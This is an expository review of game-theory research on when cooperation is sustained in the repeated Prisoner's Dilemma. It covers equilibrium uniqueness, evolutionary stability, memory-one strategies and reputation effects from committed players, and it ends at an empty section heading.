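# Cooperation in repeated games when strategies are unrestricted or some players are committed

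## The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and what a uniqueness claim says

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each player gets a higher payoff by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better when both cooperate than when both defect. Economists, biologists and computer scientists use the game as the simplest model of a conflict between individual and shared interests, such as a trade in which either side could cheat. Players who meet once and care only about their own payoffs will both defect. Players who meet repeatedly may cooperate, because defecting in one round can lower a player's payoffs in later rounds.

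There is a large literature on which rules of play can sustain cooperation. Some of its results are uniqueness claims, that is, claims that one simple rule, or one simple mixture of rules, is the only way to do it. The significance of such a claim depends on which rules the proof allows the players to use and whether it assumes that every player tries to maximize their payoff.

### The game played once

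A Prisoner's Dilemma has four payoffs, but two numbers are enough to describe it. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, a survey of laboratory experiments, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) subtract the payoff for mutual defection from all four payoffs, then divide the results by the difference between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Each player then gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 0 from mutual defection, and the two remaining numbers are the players' payoffs when one cooperates and the other defects. Each cell below gives the row player's payoff first.

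| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1, 1 | −l, 1+g |
| **Defect** | 1+g, −l | 0, 0 |

Both g and l are positive. Here g is the extra payoff from defecting against a cooperator (1+g instead of 1), and l is the extra payoff from defecting against a defector (0 instead of −l). Most authors also require g < 1+l, so that mutual cooperation gives the largest total payoff. For instance, a game with raw payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 has g = l = 0.5 after normalization.

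Whether g or l is larger will matter later. Heller and Mohlin (2018), in *Observations on Cooperation*, call a game offensive when g is larger, so that defecting gains more against a cooperator than against a defector, and defensive when l is larger. Other papers call offensive games submodular and defensive ones supermodular. Their defensive example has g = 1 and l = 3, so a lone defector gets 2 and the lone cooperator gets −3. Heller and Mohlin's offensive example has g = 2.3 and l = 1.7, so the corresponding payoffs are 3.3 and −1.7.

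Suppose a player thinks the partner will defect with probability p. Defecting then gains an average of (1−p)g + pl over cooperating, which is 1 + 2p in the defensive example and 2.3 − 0.6p in the offensive one. Both are positive for every p, so in a single round the player defects in either game. But the gain rises with p in the defensive game and falls with p in the offensive one, where it is largest against a partner who looks certain to cooperate. Once players can see something of a partner's past, this difference determines whom they want to punish.

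### Strategies, discounting and equilibrium

In the repeated game, players play the same round over and over and weight later payoffs by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1. A payoff one round away counts δ times as much as a payoff now, and a payoff two rounds away counts δ² times as much. δ can represent the players' patience or the probability that another round follows. Experimenters use the second interpretation to create an "infinitely" repeated game in the laboratory. With a continuation probability of 0.9, for example, play lasts ten rounds on average. Multiplying the discounted sum of payoffs by 1−δ puts it on the scale of a single round, so mutual cooperation forever is worth exactly 1.

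A strategy is a rule that gives a player's action, possibly random, after every history the player can have seen. In a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma repeated for three rounds, there are 21 such histories (one before the first round, four before the second and sixteen before the third), so each player has more than two million deterministic strategies. A strategy is a best reply to the other players' strategies if no other strategy earns more against them. Strategies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best reply to the rest.

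Five strategies turn up throughout the literature. All of them can be written as a first move plus a response to the round just played:

| Strategy | First round | After both cooperated | After only the partner defected | After only the player defected | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | D | D | D | D | D |
| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C | C |
| Tit for tat | C | C | D | C | D |
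| Grim trigger | C | C | D | D | D |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | C | C | D | D | C |

Tit for tat copies the partner's last move. Grim trigger cooperates until somebody defects and then defects for ever. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last action after a good payoff (1 or 1+g) and switches after a bad one. When two players both use the same one of these strategies, they cooperate throughout, so an observer could not tell which of the three they were using. If one player defects once by mistake, however, the strategies lead to different behaviour. Two tit-for-tat players then take turns defecting indefinitely, two grim-trigger players never cooperate again, and two win-stay, lose-shift players both defect once and then return to cooperation.

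Whether grim trigger can hold cooperation together is a short calculation. Against a grim-trigger partner, cooperating for ever is worth 1. A player who defects gets 1+g in that round, and after that the partner always defects, so the best the player can do is defect too and collect 0. The deviation is worth (1−δ)(1+g), and it fails to pay when

1 ≥ (1−δ)(1+g), that is, when δ ≥ g/(1+g).

With g = 1, the threshold is 1/2. At δ = 0.4 the deviator gets 1.2 and cooperation collapses, while at δ = 0.6 the deviator gets 0.8 and cooperation holds. In the offensive example, where g = 2.3, players need a discount factor of about 0.7. The threshold does not depend on l, because a player who defects first never cooperates while the other defects. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) gives the general version of this condition, which is that the one-round gain from deviating must not exceed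 δ/(1−δ) times the per-round loss that follows.

### The folk theorem

Grim trigger is one of many equilibria. Always defect is another, at every discount factor, because nobody gains by cooperating with a partner who will defect regardless. Others fall in between. For example, two players could cooperate in odd rounds and defect in even ones, switching to permanent defection if either departs from the schedule. The same kind of calculation shows that this is an equilibrium when δ² ≥ g/(1+g), which for g = 1 means a δ of at least about 0.71.

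The folk theorem describes which average payoffs sufficiently patient players can get in equilibrium when they see every past action. It got its name because it was common knowledge among game theorists before anyone could claim credit for it. Wolitzky traces early versions to several authors in the 1970s and the form he uses to Fudenberg and Maskin in 1986. The theorem covers every pair of average payoffs that some mixture of outcomes could produce and that gives each player more than the other could hold them down to (0 in the Prisoner's Dilemma), except pairs on the very edge of that region. For each such pair, there is a discount factor below 1 above which some subgame perfect equilibrium yields exactly those payoffs. Subgame perfect means that the players would still want to carry out their strategies after any history, including one in which somebody has deviated.

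In the game with g = 1 and l = 3, the region has corners at (0, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1.25) and (1.25, 0). The possible outcomes among patient players therefore include full cooperation, near-total defection, and an arrangement in which one player gets almost 1.25 and the other almost nothing. The theorem describes the possible payoffs, and there are even more possible strategies, since many different rules lead to the same payoffs.

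Economists have tended to regard the multiplicity of equilibria as a weakness. Dal Bó and Fréchette quote Jean Tirole, who called it "an embarrassment of riches". They pooled data from 15 papers in which people played the game, in most cases repeatedly with a fixed partner. The data suggest that the complaint is fair, because people often defect even when cooperation can be sustained in equilibrium. For g = l = 0.5, grim trigger is an equilibrium whenever δ is at least 1/3. Yet they estimate that first-round cooperation in a person's fifteenth repeated game is about 50% when the continuation probability is 0.5 and about 81% when it is 0.895.

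A uniqueness theorem should therefore be surprising. Since the standard assumptions allow almost any outcome, a proof that only one is possible must rest on different assumptions. Usually the set of strategies is smaller, equilibrium requires more than that nobody gains by deviating, or some players do not maximise their payoffs.

### What "the only one" can mean

Writers use the word "unique" for at least three different claims, and a proof of one does not establish another.

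A uniqueness claim is a claim that only one outcome is possible. The standard example is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which both players know which round is last. Neither has anything to lose by defecting in that round, so both defect. Play in the second-to-last round therefore can't affect the future either, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Defection in every round is the only equilibrium outcome, however long the game. A theorem of this kind establishes the outcome but may not determine how many strategies lead to it.

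A narrower claim is that only one pattern of strategies can support a given outcome. Heller and Mohlin's central theorem is of this type. They prove that only one pattern sustains full cooperation in defensive games with changing partners, under a restriction on strategies. They call the pattern "essentially" unique because details such as a mixing probability can vary between equilibria while the overall shape stays the same. The theorem does not guarantee cooperation, because the same model always has another equilibrium in which every payoff-maximising player defects all the time.

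The remaining claim is that if strategies compete and the more successful ones spread, only one survives. Tit for tat owes much of its fame to a similar kind of competition. It won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournament, in which programs submitted by game theorists played each other in games of two hundred rounds. Winning a tournament depends on who entered, though, and other researchers later proposed win-stay, lose-shift as the better strategy. The formal concept is an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that does strictly better than any rival while the rival is rare. *In and out of equilibrium I* (García and van Veelen, 2016) starts from the fact that the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has no such strategy. The game does have many neutrally stable strategies, against which a rare rival can do equally well but no better.

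Simulations are consistent with this. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, let populations of 512 and 1,024 simple programs reproduce in proportion to their payoffs, with occasional random changes to a program and no cap on its size. Average payoffs rose towards the level of full cooperation, fell back towards that of defection, and rose again. No cooperative strategy lasted permanently, even though the continuation probability of 0.75 was well above what grim trigger needs to be an equilibrium with their payoffs, which were the 4, 3, 1 and 0 converted above.

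### The same partner or a new one each round

So far the same two players have met in every round. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019) think this is natural for a business partnership or a price-fixing agreement between a few firms, where the relationship has a definite start and the parties are fairly sophisticated. They find it much less convincing to assume that a large population has a fixed membership, a common starting date and a shared calendar.

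The alternative is random matching, in which every player meets a new partner from a large population each round. Grim trigger in its simple form is then a weak deterrent, because the victim of a defection may never meet the culprit again. If players can recognise one another, they could run a separate grim trigger with each acquaintance, but Wolitzky points out that this works only if each pair meets often. In a population of 1,000, a given pair meets about once in 999 rounds, and at δ = 0.99 a payoff that far off counts for less than a ten-thousandth of a payoff today. Punishment therefore has to come from third parties, who need to know something about what the culprit did. In Heller and Mohlin's model, each player sees a sample of k actions that the partner took against other people before the two play each other.

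Moving from fixed pairs to changing partners can reverse the predicted effect of l. In the fixed-pair experiments that Dal Bó and Fréchette collected, cooperation falls as l rises, which makes sense if l measures what a player risks by cooperating first. Heller and Mohlin predict that with changing partners, a higher l makes cooperation easier to sustain. This is because a higher l gives players a self-interested reason to defect against someone whose record looks bad, and cooperation among strangers depends on players being willing to do that.

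The phrase "unrestricted strategies" also means different things in the two settings. Between fixed partners, an unrestricted strategy is any rule based on the full list of both players' past actions. Under random matching, each player has a private history, which consists of the records seen so far, the player's own actions and those of past partners. An unrestricted strategy may use all of this and the date. Heller and Mohlin's main theorems are restricted to stationary strategies, which depend only on what the player observes about the current partner. If the sample contains two actions, the player can see zero, one or two defections, so there are eight deterministic stationary strategies, while the unrestricted set is infinite.

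Committed players, who follow a fixed strategy whether or not it benefits them, also matter differently in a fixed pair and in a large population. In a fixed pair, each player gives some probability to the partner being committed and revises it as play goes on. In a large population, committed players are a small share of the people one meets. If they are 1% of the population, a player meets about ten of them in a thousand rounds, and a defection on a stranger's record might be due to one. Wolitzky discusses populations where each player has a small, independent chance of being committed to always defecting. Heller and Mohlin allow a mixture of committed strategies, at least one of which takes both actions with positive probability after every record, so that every possible record turns up. They then examine what happens to equilibrium as the committed share shrinks towards zero.

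### Why the set of strategies matters

A uniqueness result that is correct for a small set of strategies can be false for a larger one. Let g = 1, l = 3 and δ = 0.6, and suppose two fixed partners may use only always cooperate, always defect or grim trigger. Grim trigger is then the only equilibrium in which both use the same strategy and cooperate throughout, since a player facing always cooperate would switch to always defect and earn 2 a round. If the partners may also use tit for tat, grim trigger is no longer the only such equilibrium. Against tit for tat, permanent defection earns 0.8, alternating between defection and cooperation earns 0.125, and steady cooperation earns 1, so tit for tat is also a best reply to itself.

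Enlarging the set of strategies can destroy equilibria too. If the players can use only always cooperate and grim trigger, both playing always cooperate is an equilibrium, but it stops being one when always defect is added. Each added strategy could form part of a new equilibrium or be a profitable deviation from an existing one, so one cannot tell in advance whether enlarging the set will leave more equilibria or fewer.

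As in the toy example, restricting players to simple strategies in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma does not reliably give fewer equilibria, or the same ones. When players may use any strategy, a known last round forces defection in every round. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes the case where players are instead small automata, programs with a limited number of internal states. An automaton with too few states cannot count to the last round, so the backward argument cannot start and other equilibria may appear.

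None of the rules in the table of five can express the odd-and-even schedule, because none of them depends on the round number, or on a deviation from two rounds ago once both players have defected in between. A search confined to rules of that form would miss this equilibrium and every other one that depends on the round number. For the same reason, Heller and Mohlin limit their uniqueness claim to stationary strategies. When they lift that restriction, a variant of their pattern still sustains cooperation, but they can no longer prove that it is the only one that does.

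## Two fixed players: which cooperative strategies survive every rival strategy

Evolutionary game theorists have tried to choose among the many equilibria of the folk theorem by asking which strategies would last in a population. Individuals pair off, each pair plays one whole repeated game, and strategies that earn more become more common. Nobody changes partner during a game, so each game still has two fixed players, and the population supplies the rival strategies.

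### Newcomers that do no harm by themselves

In symbols, with U(s, t) as the payoff of strategy s against strategy t, s is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy t, either

U(s, s) > U(t, s), or

U(s, s) = U(t, s) and U(s, t) > U(t, t).

A rare newcomer t meets residents almost every time, so its payoff against s matters most. If t does exactly as well against s as s does against itself, the rare games against newcomers break the tie, and s must do better against t than t does against itself. Neutral stability also allows a tie in this second comparison.

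Boyd and Lorberbaum argued in 1987 that no pure strategy, meaning one that never randomises, is evolutionarily stable. Dal Bó and Pujals (2018), in *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation*, attribute this to histories that never occur. Two copies of a pure strategy always produce the same sequence of play, which is only one of the 64 possible over three rounds. A rival could respond differently to the other 63 without changing anyone's payoff, so some rival always ties with the resident strategy on every comparison. Lorberbaum later extended the result to strategies that randomise.

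García and van Veelen prove that if the continuation probability is high enough, every equilibrium population is vulnerable to what game theorists call an indirect invasion. A neutral newcomer, which only ties with the residents, can spread by chance and thereby give a second newcomer an advantage.

Suppose that g = 1, δ = 0.9 and everyone plays tit for tat. A lone player who always defects earns 0.2, while the residents earn 1. Now let always cooperate appear. It earns 1 against tit for tat and 1 against itself, exactly as tit for tat does, so selection does not act on either and their shares drift. If a share x of the population plays always cooperate, a lone defector earns

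2x + 0.2(1 − x) = 0.2 + 1.8x,

which is more than 1 as soon as x exceeds 4/9.

The effect of a few defectors depends on how far the population has drifted toward always cooperate. The standard model is the replicator dynamic, in which a strategy's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population average. If the defectors arrive when always cooperate's share, x, is between 4/9 and 8/9, they multiply at first, mostly at the expense of always cooperate. Tit for tat loses much less to them, so its share grows and it eventually drives them out. In a population that starts at two-thirds always cooperate, that strategy ends at about 16%. Above 8/9, there is too little tit for tat to stop the defectors, and they take over.

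Drift on that scale needs a finite population and time. A single neutral mutant in a population of N has a 1/N chance of eventually replacing everyone else. That chance is small when N is 512, but mutants keep appearing. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* uses a mutation probability of one in 10,000, which produces a new mutant about every twenty generations in a population of that size.

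The same process can also take a population from defection to cooperation. In a population of always defect, a suspicious version of tit for tat, which defects first and then copies its partner, is neutral because nobody cooperates with it. Once suspicious tit for tat is common, a strategy that cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies its partner can invade. Against suspicious tit for tat, this strategy loses l in the first round, and both sides cooperate from the second round on. With l = 3 and δ = 0.9, it earns 0.6 against suspicious tit for tat and −0.57 against always defect, so it can invade once suspicious tit for tat makes up about 49% of the population.

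According to *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, indirect invasions account for more than 80% of the moves out of equilibrium in simulated populations of over 500, and for up to 100% in populations of 1,000. The count excludes new strategies that never exceed a tenth of the population, so these figures reflect real departures from equilibrium. The simulations assume that players never make mistakes.

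### What mistakes change

In 1989 Boyd pointed out that ties of this kind depend on perfect execution. If every player has a small chance in each round of doing the opposite of what the strategy prescribes, every history occurs sooner or later. Any two different strategies will then eventually prescribe different actions, and their payoffs may differ. Some strategies can therefore be evolutionarily stable.

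This does not single out one strategy. Dal Bó and Pujals note that Boyd, and later Kim, showed that many subgame perfect strategies can be evolutionarily stable for a given level of patience and rate of mistakes. Mistakes also don't always break the tie in favour of the resident. Over a very long game, two tit-for-tat players who occasionally slip will spend about a quarter of their rounds in each of the four possible outcomes. With g = 1 and l = 3, their average payoff is (1 + 2 − 3 + 0)/4 = 0, no better than permanent defection. Always cooperate earns nearly 1 against tit for tat, because each slip leads to only one round of retaliation. It therefore has a large advantage in a population of tit for tat, where it would be neutral if nobody made mistakes.

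Dal Bó and Pujals therefore require more than stability at one level of patience and error. A strategy has a uniformly large basin of attraction, in their definition, if the replicator dynamic returns the population to it whenever all other strategies together make up no more than some fixed share K of the population. The same K has to work for every finite collection of rivals, however complex, and for all discount factors close enough to 1 and all mistake probabilities close enough to 0. Fudenberg and Maskin had earlier derived cooperation from a similar requirement, but they considered only strategies of finite complexity and one rival at a time.

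Dal Bó and Pujals prove that a strategy can defeat each of two rivals separately, from any starting mix, and still lose to a small group containing both. To illustrate with invented payoffs, suppose a resident strategy earns 1 against everyone. Rivals A and B each earn 0.98 against the resident and against their own kind, but 3 against each other. Either rival alone dies out from any starting share below 100%. If each enters with a little over 1% of the population, both earn more than the resident and spread.

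Always defect does not have a uniformly large basin. With g = 1 and l = 3 and no mistakes, a newcomer playing grim trigger loses 3 once against a defector but gets 1 in every round against another newcomer. The single loss matters less as players become more patient. Always defect can repel grim trigger up to a population share of about 27% at δ = 0.9, but only about 3% at δ = 0.99. This threshold goes to zero as δ approaches 1.

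Grim trigger has the same problem indirectly. Consider a rival that plays grim trigger but starts afresh if both players defect in the first round. The two strategies behave differently only if both players defect by mistake in that round, which happens once in 10,000 games when the mistake probability is 1%. After that, grim trigger defects for ever and the rival plays grim trigger from the beginning, so the comparison is again between always defect and grim trigger. The rarity of this accident doesn't affect the size of the basin, which depends on the ratio between what the rival gains against its own kind and what it loses against grim trigger, because the factor of one in 10,000 cancels out of the ratio. Dal Bó and Pujals extend the argument to every unforgiving strategy, meaning any strategy that defects for ever after some history.

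Their result on cooperation concerns symmetric strategies. A strategy is symmetric if it prescribes the same action when the two players' past moves are swapped, so it responds the same way whichever player defected. Always defect, always cooperate, grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift are symmetric, but tit for tat is not. If a symmetric strategy has a uniformly large basin, then after every history, even one full of defections, two players who use it get a payoff that approaches that of permanent cooperation as players become patient and mistakes become much rarer than 1−δ.

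The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the resident strategy is symmetric and earns less than the full cooperative payoff of 1 after some history. A rival can cooperate at that point, keep cooperating if its partner does too, and otherwise return to imitating the resident. Against its own kind, the rival earns 1. For the resident to keep a basin of fixed size, the rival must lose a substantial amount whenever it tries this against the resident. But the failed attempt creates a new history, after which the resident's payoff must be even lower. Repeating the step pushes payoffs below any bound, which is impossible.

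The conclusion is weaker for strategies that are not symmetric. A strategy that can repel every invasion up to a share k must earn more than k against itself after every history, so one that repels invasions of 30% must earn at least 30% of the cooperative payoff.

Dal Bó and Pujals prove that win-stay, lose-shift has a uniformly large basin under certain conditions. One necessary condition is g ≤ δ, because a single defection against win-stay, lose-shift gains g now but leads to one round of mutual defection afterwards. If g is 1 or more, the strategy is not an equilibrium at any δ below 1. Dal Bó and Pujals acknowledge that experiments have given the strategy little support. They suggest testing whether it survives once most people already use it, which is closer to what their theorem is about.

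Another limitation is that the replicator dynamic assumes an infinitely large population, in which even a tiny difference in payoffs has its full effect. When mistakes are rare, a strategy earns almost the same as a near-copy that differs from it only after a mistake. In a finite population, chance can outweigh such a small difference, and the kind of drift that undermined tit for tat can start again.

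### Memory-one strategies and partners

Most research on the evolution of cooperation uses a much smaller set of strategies. A memory-one strategy consists of a probability of cooperating in the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. All five strategies in the earlier table have this form, with every probability equal to 0 or 1. A reactive strategy is simpler and responds only to the partner's last move.

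Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund (2015), in *Partners or rivals?*, identify the memory-one strategies they call partners. With a partner, both players can share the full gains from cooperation, and a player who tries to get more than an equal share ends up with less. Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, define a partner as a strategy that is never the first to defect and that sustains full cooperation as a Nash equilibrium.

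A partner strategy has to withstand every alternative, as any Nash equilibrium does, but a result by Press and Dyson means that checking this doesn't require comparing it with all of them. Their 2012 paper is best known for strategies that force a fixed linear relation between the two players' payoffs, including extortionate ones that guarantee a player, say, twice the opponent's payoff. It also shows that a longer memory gives no advantage against a fixed opponent with a short one. For any long-memory strategy played against a given memory-one strategy, some memory-one strategy gives both players the same payoffs.

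The opponent reacts only to the last round, so payoffs depend only on how often a player cooperates after each of that round's four possible outcomes. A player with an elaborate rule for when to cooperate would get the same payoff by cooperating at those average rates instead.

LaPorte, Hilbe and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff equivalence and complete strategy spaces of direct reciprocity*, give an example in which the opponent remembers even less, just how many of the two players cooperated in the last round. The player always cooperates after being the only one to defect, and cooperates with probability 1/4 after being the only one to cooperate. In the long run, the player is the defector in a quarter of the rounds with exactly one defection, and the opponent is the defector in the other three quarters. The player can therefore cooperate with probability 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/4 = 7/16 after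 any such round without changing either player's payoff.

Press and Dyson studied games without discounting, and LaPorte and colleagues extend their result to any discount factor below 1. They also note, building on a theorem by Levínský and co-authors, that every reactive strategy has a best reply that never randomises and depends only on the replying player's own last move. This leaves only three kinds of behaviour to check: always cooperating, always defecting and alternating.

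This makes it easy to find partners. Generous tit for tat cooperates after its rival cooperates, and with probability q after its rival defects. Let g = 1 and l = 3, and let players care about their average payoff over a very long game. Against generous tit for tat, always cooperating earns 1, always defecting earns 2q, and alternating earns 2q − 0.5. The strategy is therefore a partner for every q up to 1/2. In the offensive example with g = 2.3 and l = 1.7, alternating is the more tempting deviation and earns 0.8 + 1.35q, so q can be at most about 0.15. Both games have a continuous range of partners, each of which withstands every rival strategy, however long the rival's memory.

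Glynatsi and colleagues characterise the longer-memory partners that react to the other player's last n moves. These strategies also sustain cooperation against opponents who remember more.

### Where the argument for short memory stops

Press and Dyson's result holds one opponent's strategy fixed, so it does not justify ignoring longer memories altogether. The averages that replace a complicated rule depend on the opponent. A player who meets tit for tat in one game and win-stay, lose-shift in the next may need a different memory-one substitute in each, so there may be no single substitute that matches the original rule's payoffs across a mixed population. The result also concerns payoffs from the start of the game. If a player switches to the substitute halfway through, the right one can depend on what has happened so far.

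Longer memory also makes friendly rivals possible. These are strategies that cooperate fully with their own kind and never let any partner earn more than they do. Murase and Baek (2023) note in *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity* that no memory-one strategy has both properties.

Other simple strategy sets lack even the safeguard that memory-one strategies have. LaPorte and colleagues examine a strategy that reacts only to the partner's last two moves. It cooperates for certain after two cooperations, with probability 0.85 after one, and never after none. In a game with g = l = 0.5, this strategy is a best reply to itself among all strategies of the same type, so a simulation limited to that type could make it look like a stable form of cooperation. But a player who alternates between cooperation and defection averages 1.025 per round against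 it, more than the 1 the strategy earns against itself. The strategy always sees one cooperation in the alternating player's last two moves and so cooperates 85% of the time, which gives that player an average of 0.775 in rounds of cooperation and 1.275 in rounds of defection. The simulation would not reveal this problem, because strategies that react only to the partner's moves cannot alternate on their own.

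LaPorte and colleagues call a set of strategies best-reply-complete if every strategy in it has a best reply that is also in the set. The set is payoff-complete if, against any of its members, a player can obtain every achievable pair of payoffs using strategies in the set. They show that both properties hold if players sort histories into categories that meet two conditions. The categories must treat the two players alike, and the previous category and the latest round must determine the new category, so that players never need information they have already forgotten. Memory-one strategies meet both conditions. Only 78,721 of the roughly ten billion ways to sort two-round histories meet the updating condition, but categories that fail can always be made finer until they meet both.

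When the set of strategies is complete, a strategy cannot be stable merely because the researcher left out its rivals. But how much cooperation evolves still depends on which new strategies tend to appear, and random memory-two strategies produce a different spread of payoffs from random memory-one strategies.

### How much cooperation to expect

Two recent papers find that longer memory leads to more cooperation, although they study very different conditions.

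In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, Nowak (2026) simulates populations that play infinitely repeated games with a small amount of noise. In each generation, individuals play a few others, compare their payoff with that of a random role model, and are more likely to copy the role model if it earned more. Sometimes they mutate instead, adopting a random strategy with many probabilities close to 0 or 1. Populations of 100 with one mutation per 10,000 updates stayed at low payoffs in many versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. With 1,000 individuals and one mutation per 100 updates, memory-one strategies reached the maximum payoff in every version Nowak tried.

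Memory length made the biggest difference when strategies were close to deterministic. Populations limited to the 16 memory-one strategies of this kind did badly in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but with the 65,536 memory-two strategies of this kind, cooperation reached its maximum in all the games. When memory-one strategies had intermediate probabilities, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma was already at its maximum, and a second round of memory mattered mainly in the Snowdrift game, where a player's best move is the opposite of the partner's.

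Nowak also studies a game where cooperating costs 95% of the benefit it gives to the partner, which corresponds to g = l = 19. Populations of 1,000 under strong selection spent more time defecting than cooperating when the mutation rate was below 0.01%, but cooperated nearly all the time when it was between 0.5% and 5%. As in the tit-for-tat example above, cooperation usually collapses because reciprocating strategies drift towards always cooperate. Frequent mutation in a large population maintains a variety of strategies, which slows this drift. If this explanation is right, the cycles that García and van Veelen predict are still possible, but populations can stay in the cooperative phase for a very long time. The finding comes from a preprint and relies on a much higher mutation rate than most earlier work assumed.

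Sun, Su and Wang (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*, take the opposite case, in which payoffs have only a slight influence on whom people imitate and mutations are very rare. Individuals occupy a network and play their neighbours. A cooperator pays a cost c to give the partner a benefit b, and the question is how large b/c must be for more than half of all actions to be cooperative. If τ is the threshold in a game played once, then with infinite repetition, no mistakes and deterministic strategies it becomes

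(5τ + 1)/(τ + 5) for reactive strategies, and

(529τ + 239)/(239τ + 529) for memory-one strategies.

On a network where a single game would need a benefit of ten times the cost, reactive strategies lower this threshold to 3.4 and memory-one strategies lower it to about 1.9. Remembering more rounds lowers it further, but the advantage of long memory shrinks when games are short, and mistakes can eliminate it. For deterministic reactive strategies, any positive rate of mistakes returns the threshold to τ, its value for a single game. Crossing the threshold changes the cooperation rate only slightly, because selection this weak keeps the rate close to one half on either side.

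### One outcome, one pattern or one survivor

The theorem of García and van Veelen rules out a unique survivor in games without mistakes, since some sequence of newcomers can displace any strategy. *In and out of Equilibrium II* (van Veelen and Garcia, 2012) finds that if more complex strategies have slightly more deducted from their payoffs, always defect is the only evolutionarily stable strategy. Against always defect, a strategy that ever cooperates earns less, and one that defects just as often but keeps track of its partner's moves has a larger deduction for complexity. Tit for tat is not stable because always cooperate earns the same payoffs against it, before deductions, and is simpler.

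Dal Bó and Pujals's theorem is the strongest case for a unique outcome. It shows that if patient players rarely make mistakes, the only symmetric strategies with a uniformly large basin are those that lead to full cooperation. The theorem rules out permanent punishment, but it does not determine which forgiving strategy the players use. Nowak's simulations also point towards a single level of payoffs in large populations with frequent mutation, but they cover only particular processes, and the runs at low mutation rates gave different results.

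Two fixed players can sustain full cooperation with more than one pattern of strategies. Generous tit for tat alone provides a whole range of them, one for each possible q. Completeness ensures that an equilibrium among memory-one strategies is still an equilibrium when players may use any strategy, but it does not exclude additional equilibria outside that set. For example, two players could respond to any defection with exactly two rounds of mutual defection and then resume cooperating. With g = 1, this is an equilibrium whenever δ + δ² ≥ 1, or δ is at least about 0.62. No deterministic memory-one strategy can express it, because after a round of mutual defection the players need to know whether it was the first or the second.

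## Two fixed players: what changes when one may be committed

In the evolutionary models above, strategies that earn too little die out, whereas a committed player never changes strategy. In a game between two fixed players, even a small chance that one of them is committed can also change what normal players do, because a normal player may gain by acting like a committed one, which economists call building a reputation.

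The effect is easiest to see when both players know which round is last, so backward induction leaves only defection. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* points out that defection is the only outcome even in correlated equilibria, where players may base their actions on related random signals. Yet in experiments, people often cooperate for much of such a game.

### A small chance of tit for tat

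Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, explain this cooperation while still assuming that players are self-interested. With a small probability μ, one player, Row, is committed to tit for tat. Otherwise Row is normal, as the other player, Column, always is. Only Row knows which type Row is. Each player's total payoff is the undiscounted sum of the payoffs from all rounds. The paper uses sequential equilibrium, which requires each player's strategy to be optimal after every history, given beliefs that follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies.

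If Row does something that tit for tat would never do, both players know that Row is normal, so backward induction applies again and they defect until the end, for a total payoff of 0. A normal Row also defects whenever Column has just defected, because cooperating would lower Row's payoff in that round and reveal that Row is normal.

Suppose n rounds remain, Column cooperated in the previous round, and Column still thinks Row is committed with probability μ. Column can cooperate until Row defects and then defect for good. This strategy earns n against a committed Row and loses at most l against a normal one, so in any equilibrium Column's expected payoff is at least μn − l. If Column defected in the previous round, restoring cooperation means losing l in one more round, and the lower bound is μ(n − 1) − 2l.

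A normal Row can imitate tit for tat. Whoever plays tit for tat ends up at most 1 + g + l behind the other player, because at most one of the other's defections goes unanswered. Column also does no worse against an imitator than against Row's equilibrium strategy, so Row can count on at least

μ(n − 1) − 3l − (1 + g).

Now let Column have just cooperated. If Row defects, Row gets at most 1 + g in this round and 0 afterwards. If Row cooperates, the worst outcome is a loss of l in this round, followed by the minimum above with one round fewer. Cooperating is therefore strictly better whenever

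n > 2 + (2 + 2g + 4l)/μ.

Until that point, a normal Row plays exactly as a committed Row would, so Column learns nothing by watching. With g = 1, l = 3 and μ = 1%, this phase lasts until about 1,600 rounds remain.

Column may still defect now and then during this phase, but each defection provokes another from Row and lowers Column's total. By comparing that cost with what Column could earn from steady cooperation, Kreps and colleagues show that the number of rounds in which anyone defects is less than

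2 + (2 + 2g + 4l)/μ + 2(2 + 2g + 5l + 2μ)/(μm),

where m is the smaller of 1 and 1 + l − g. The length of the game does not appear in this bound. In the example it comes to 6 + 54/μ, or about 5,400 rounds when μ is 1%. That is no help in a game of 1,000 rounds, but in a game of 100,000 rounds the players must both cooperate at least 94% of the time. The result holds in offensive games as well. With g = 2.3 and l = 1.7, the bound is about 8,900 rounds.

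These bounds are loose. If we exclude equilibria that are worse for both players than another equilibrium, defection can occur only in roughly the last 1,600 rounds of the defensive example, and even this is an overestimate. For g = 0.5, l = 1 and a Row who is certain to play tit for tat, the corresponding formula allows defection in the last ten rounds, but Column would defect only in the last one.

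The players can cooperate even when Column knows that Row is normal, as long as Row is not sure that Column knows. Row then imitates tit for tat, hoping to deceive Column, and Column acts deceived because it benefits from doing so. Kreps and colleagues extend this to doubts about what Row knows about Column's knowledge, and to doubts at higher levels. Cooperation breaks down only if it is common knowledge that Row is normal, meaning that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

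Every sequential equilibrium of a long enough game has cooperation in most rounds, so the possibility of a committed type changes the nearly unique outcome from defection to cooperation. The players' behavior near the end is much less clear, and Kreps and colleagues describe the equilibria there as very complex.

### Other commitments, other outcomes

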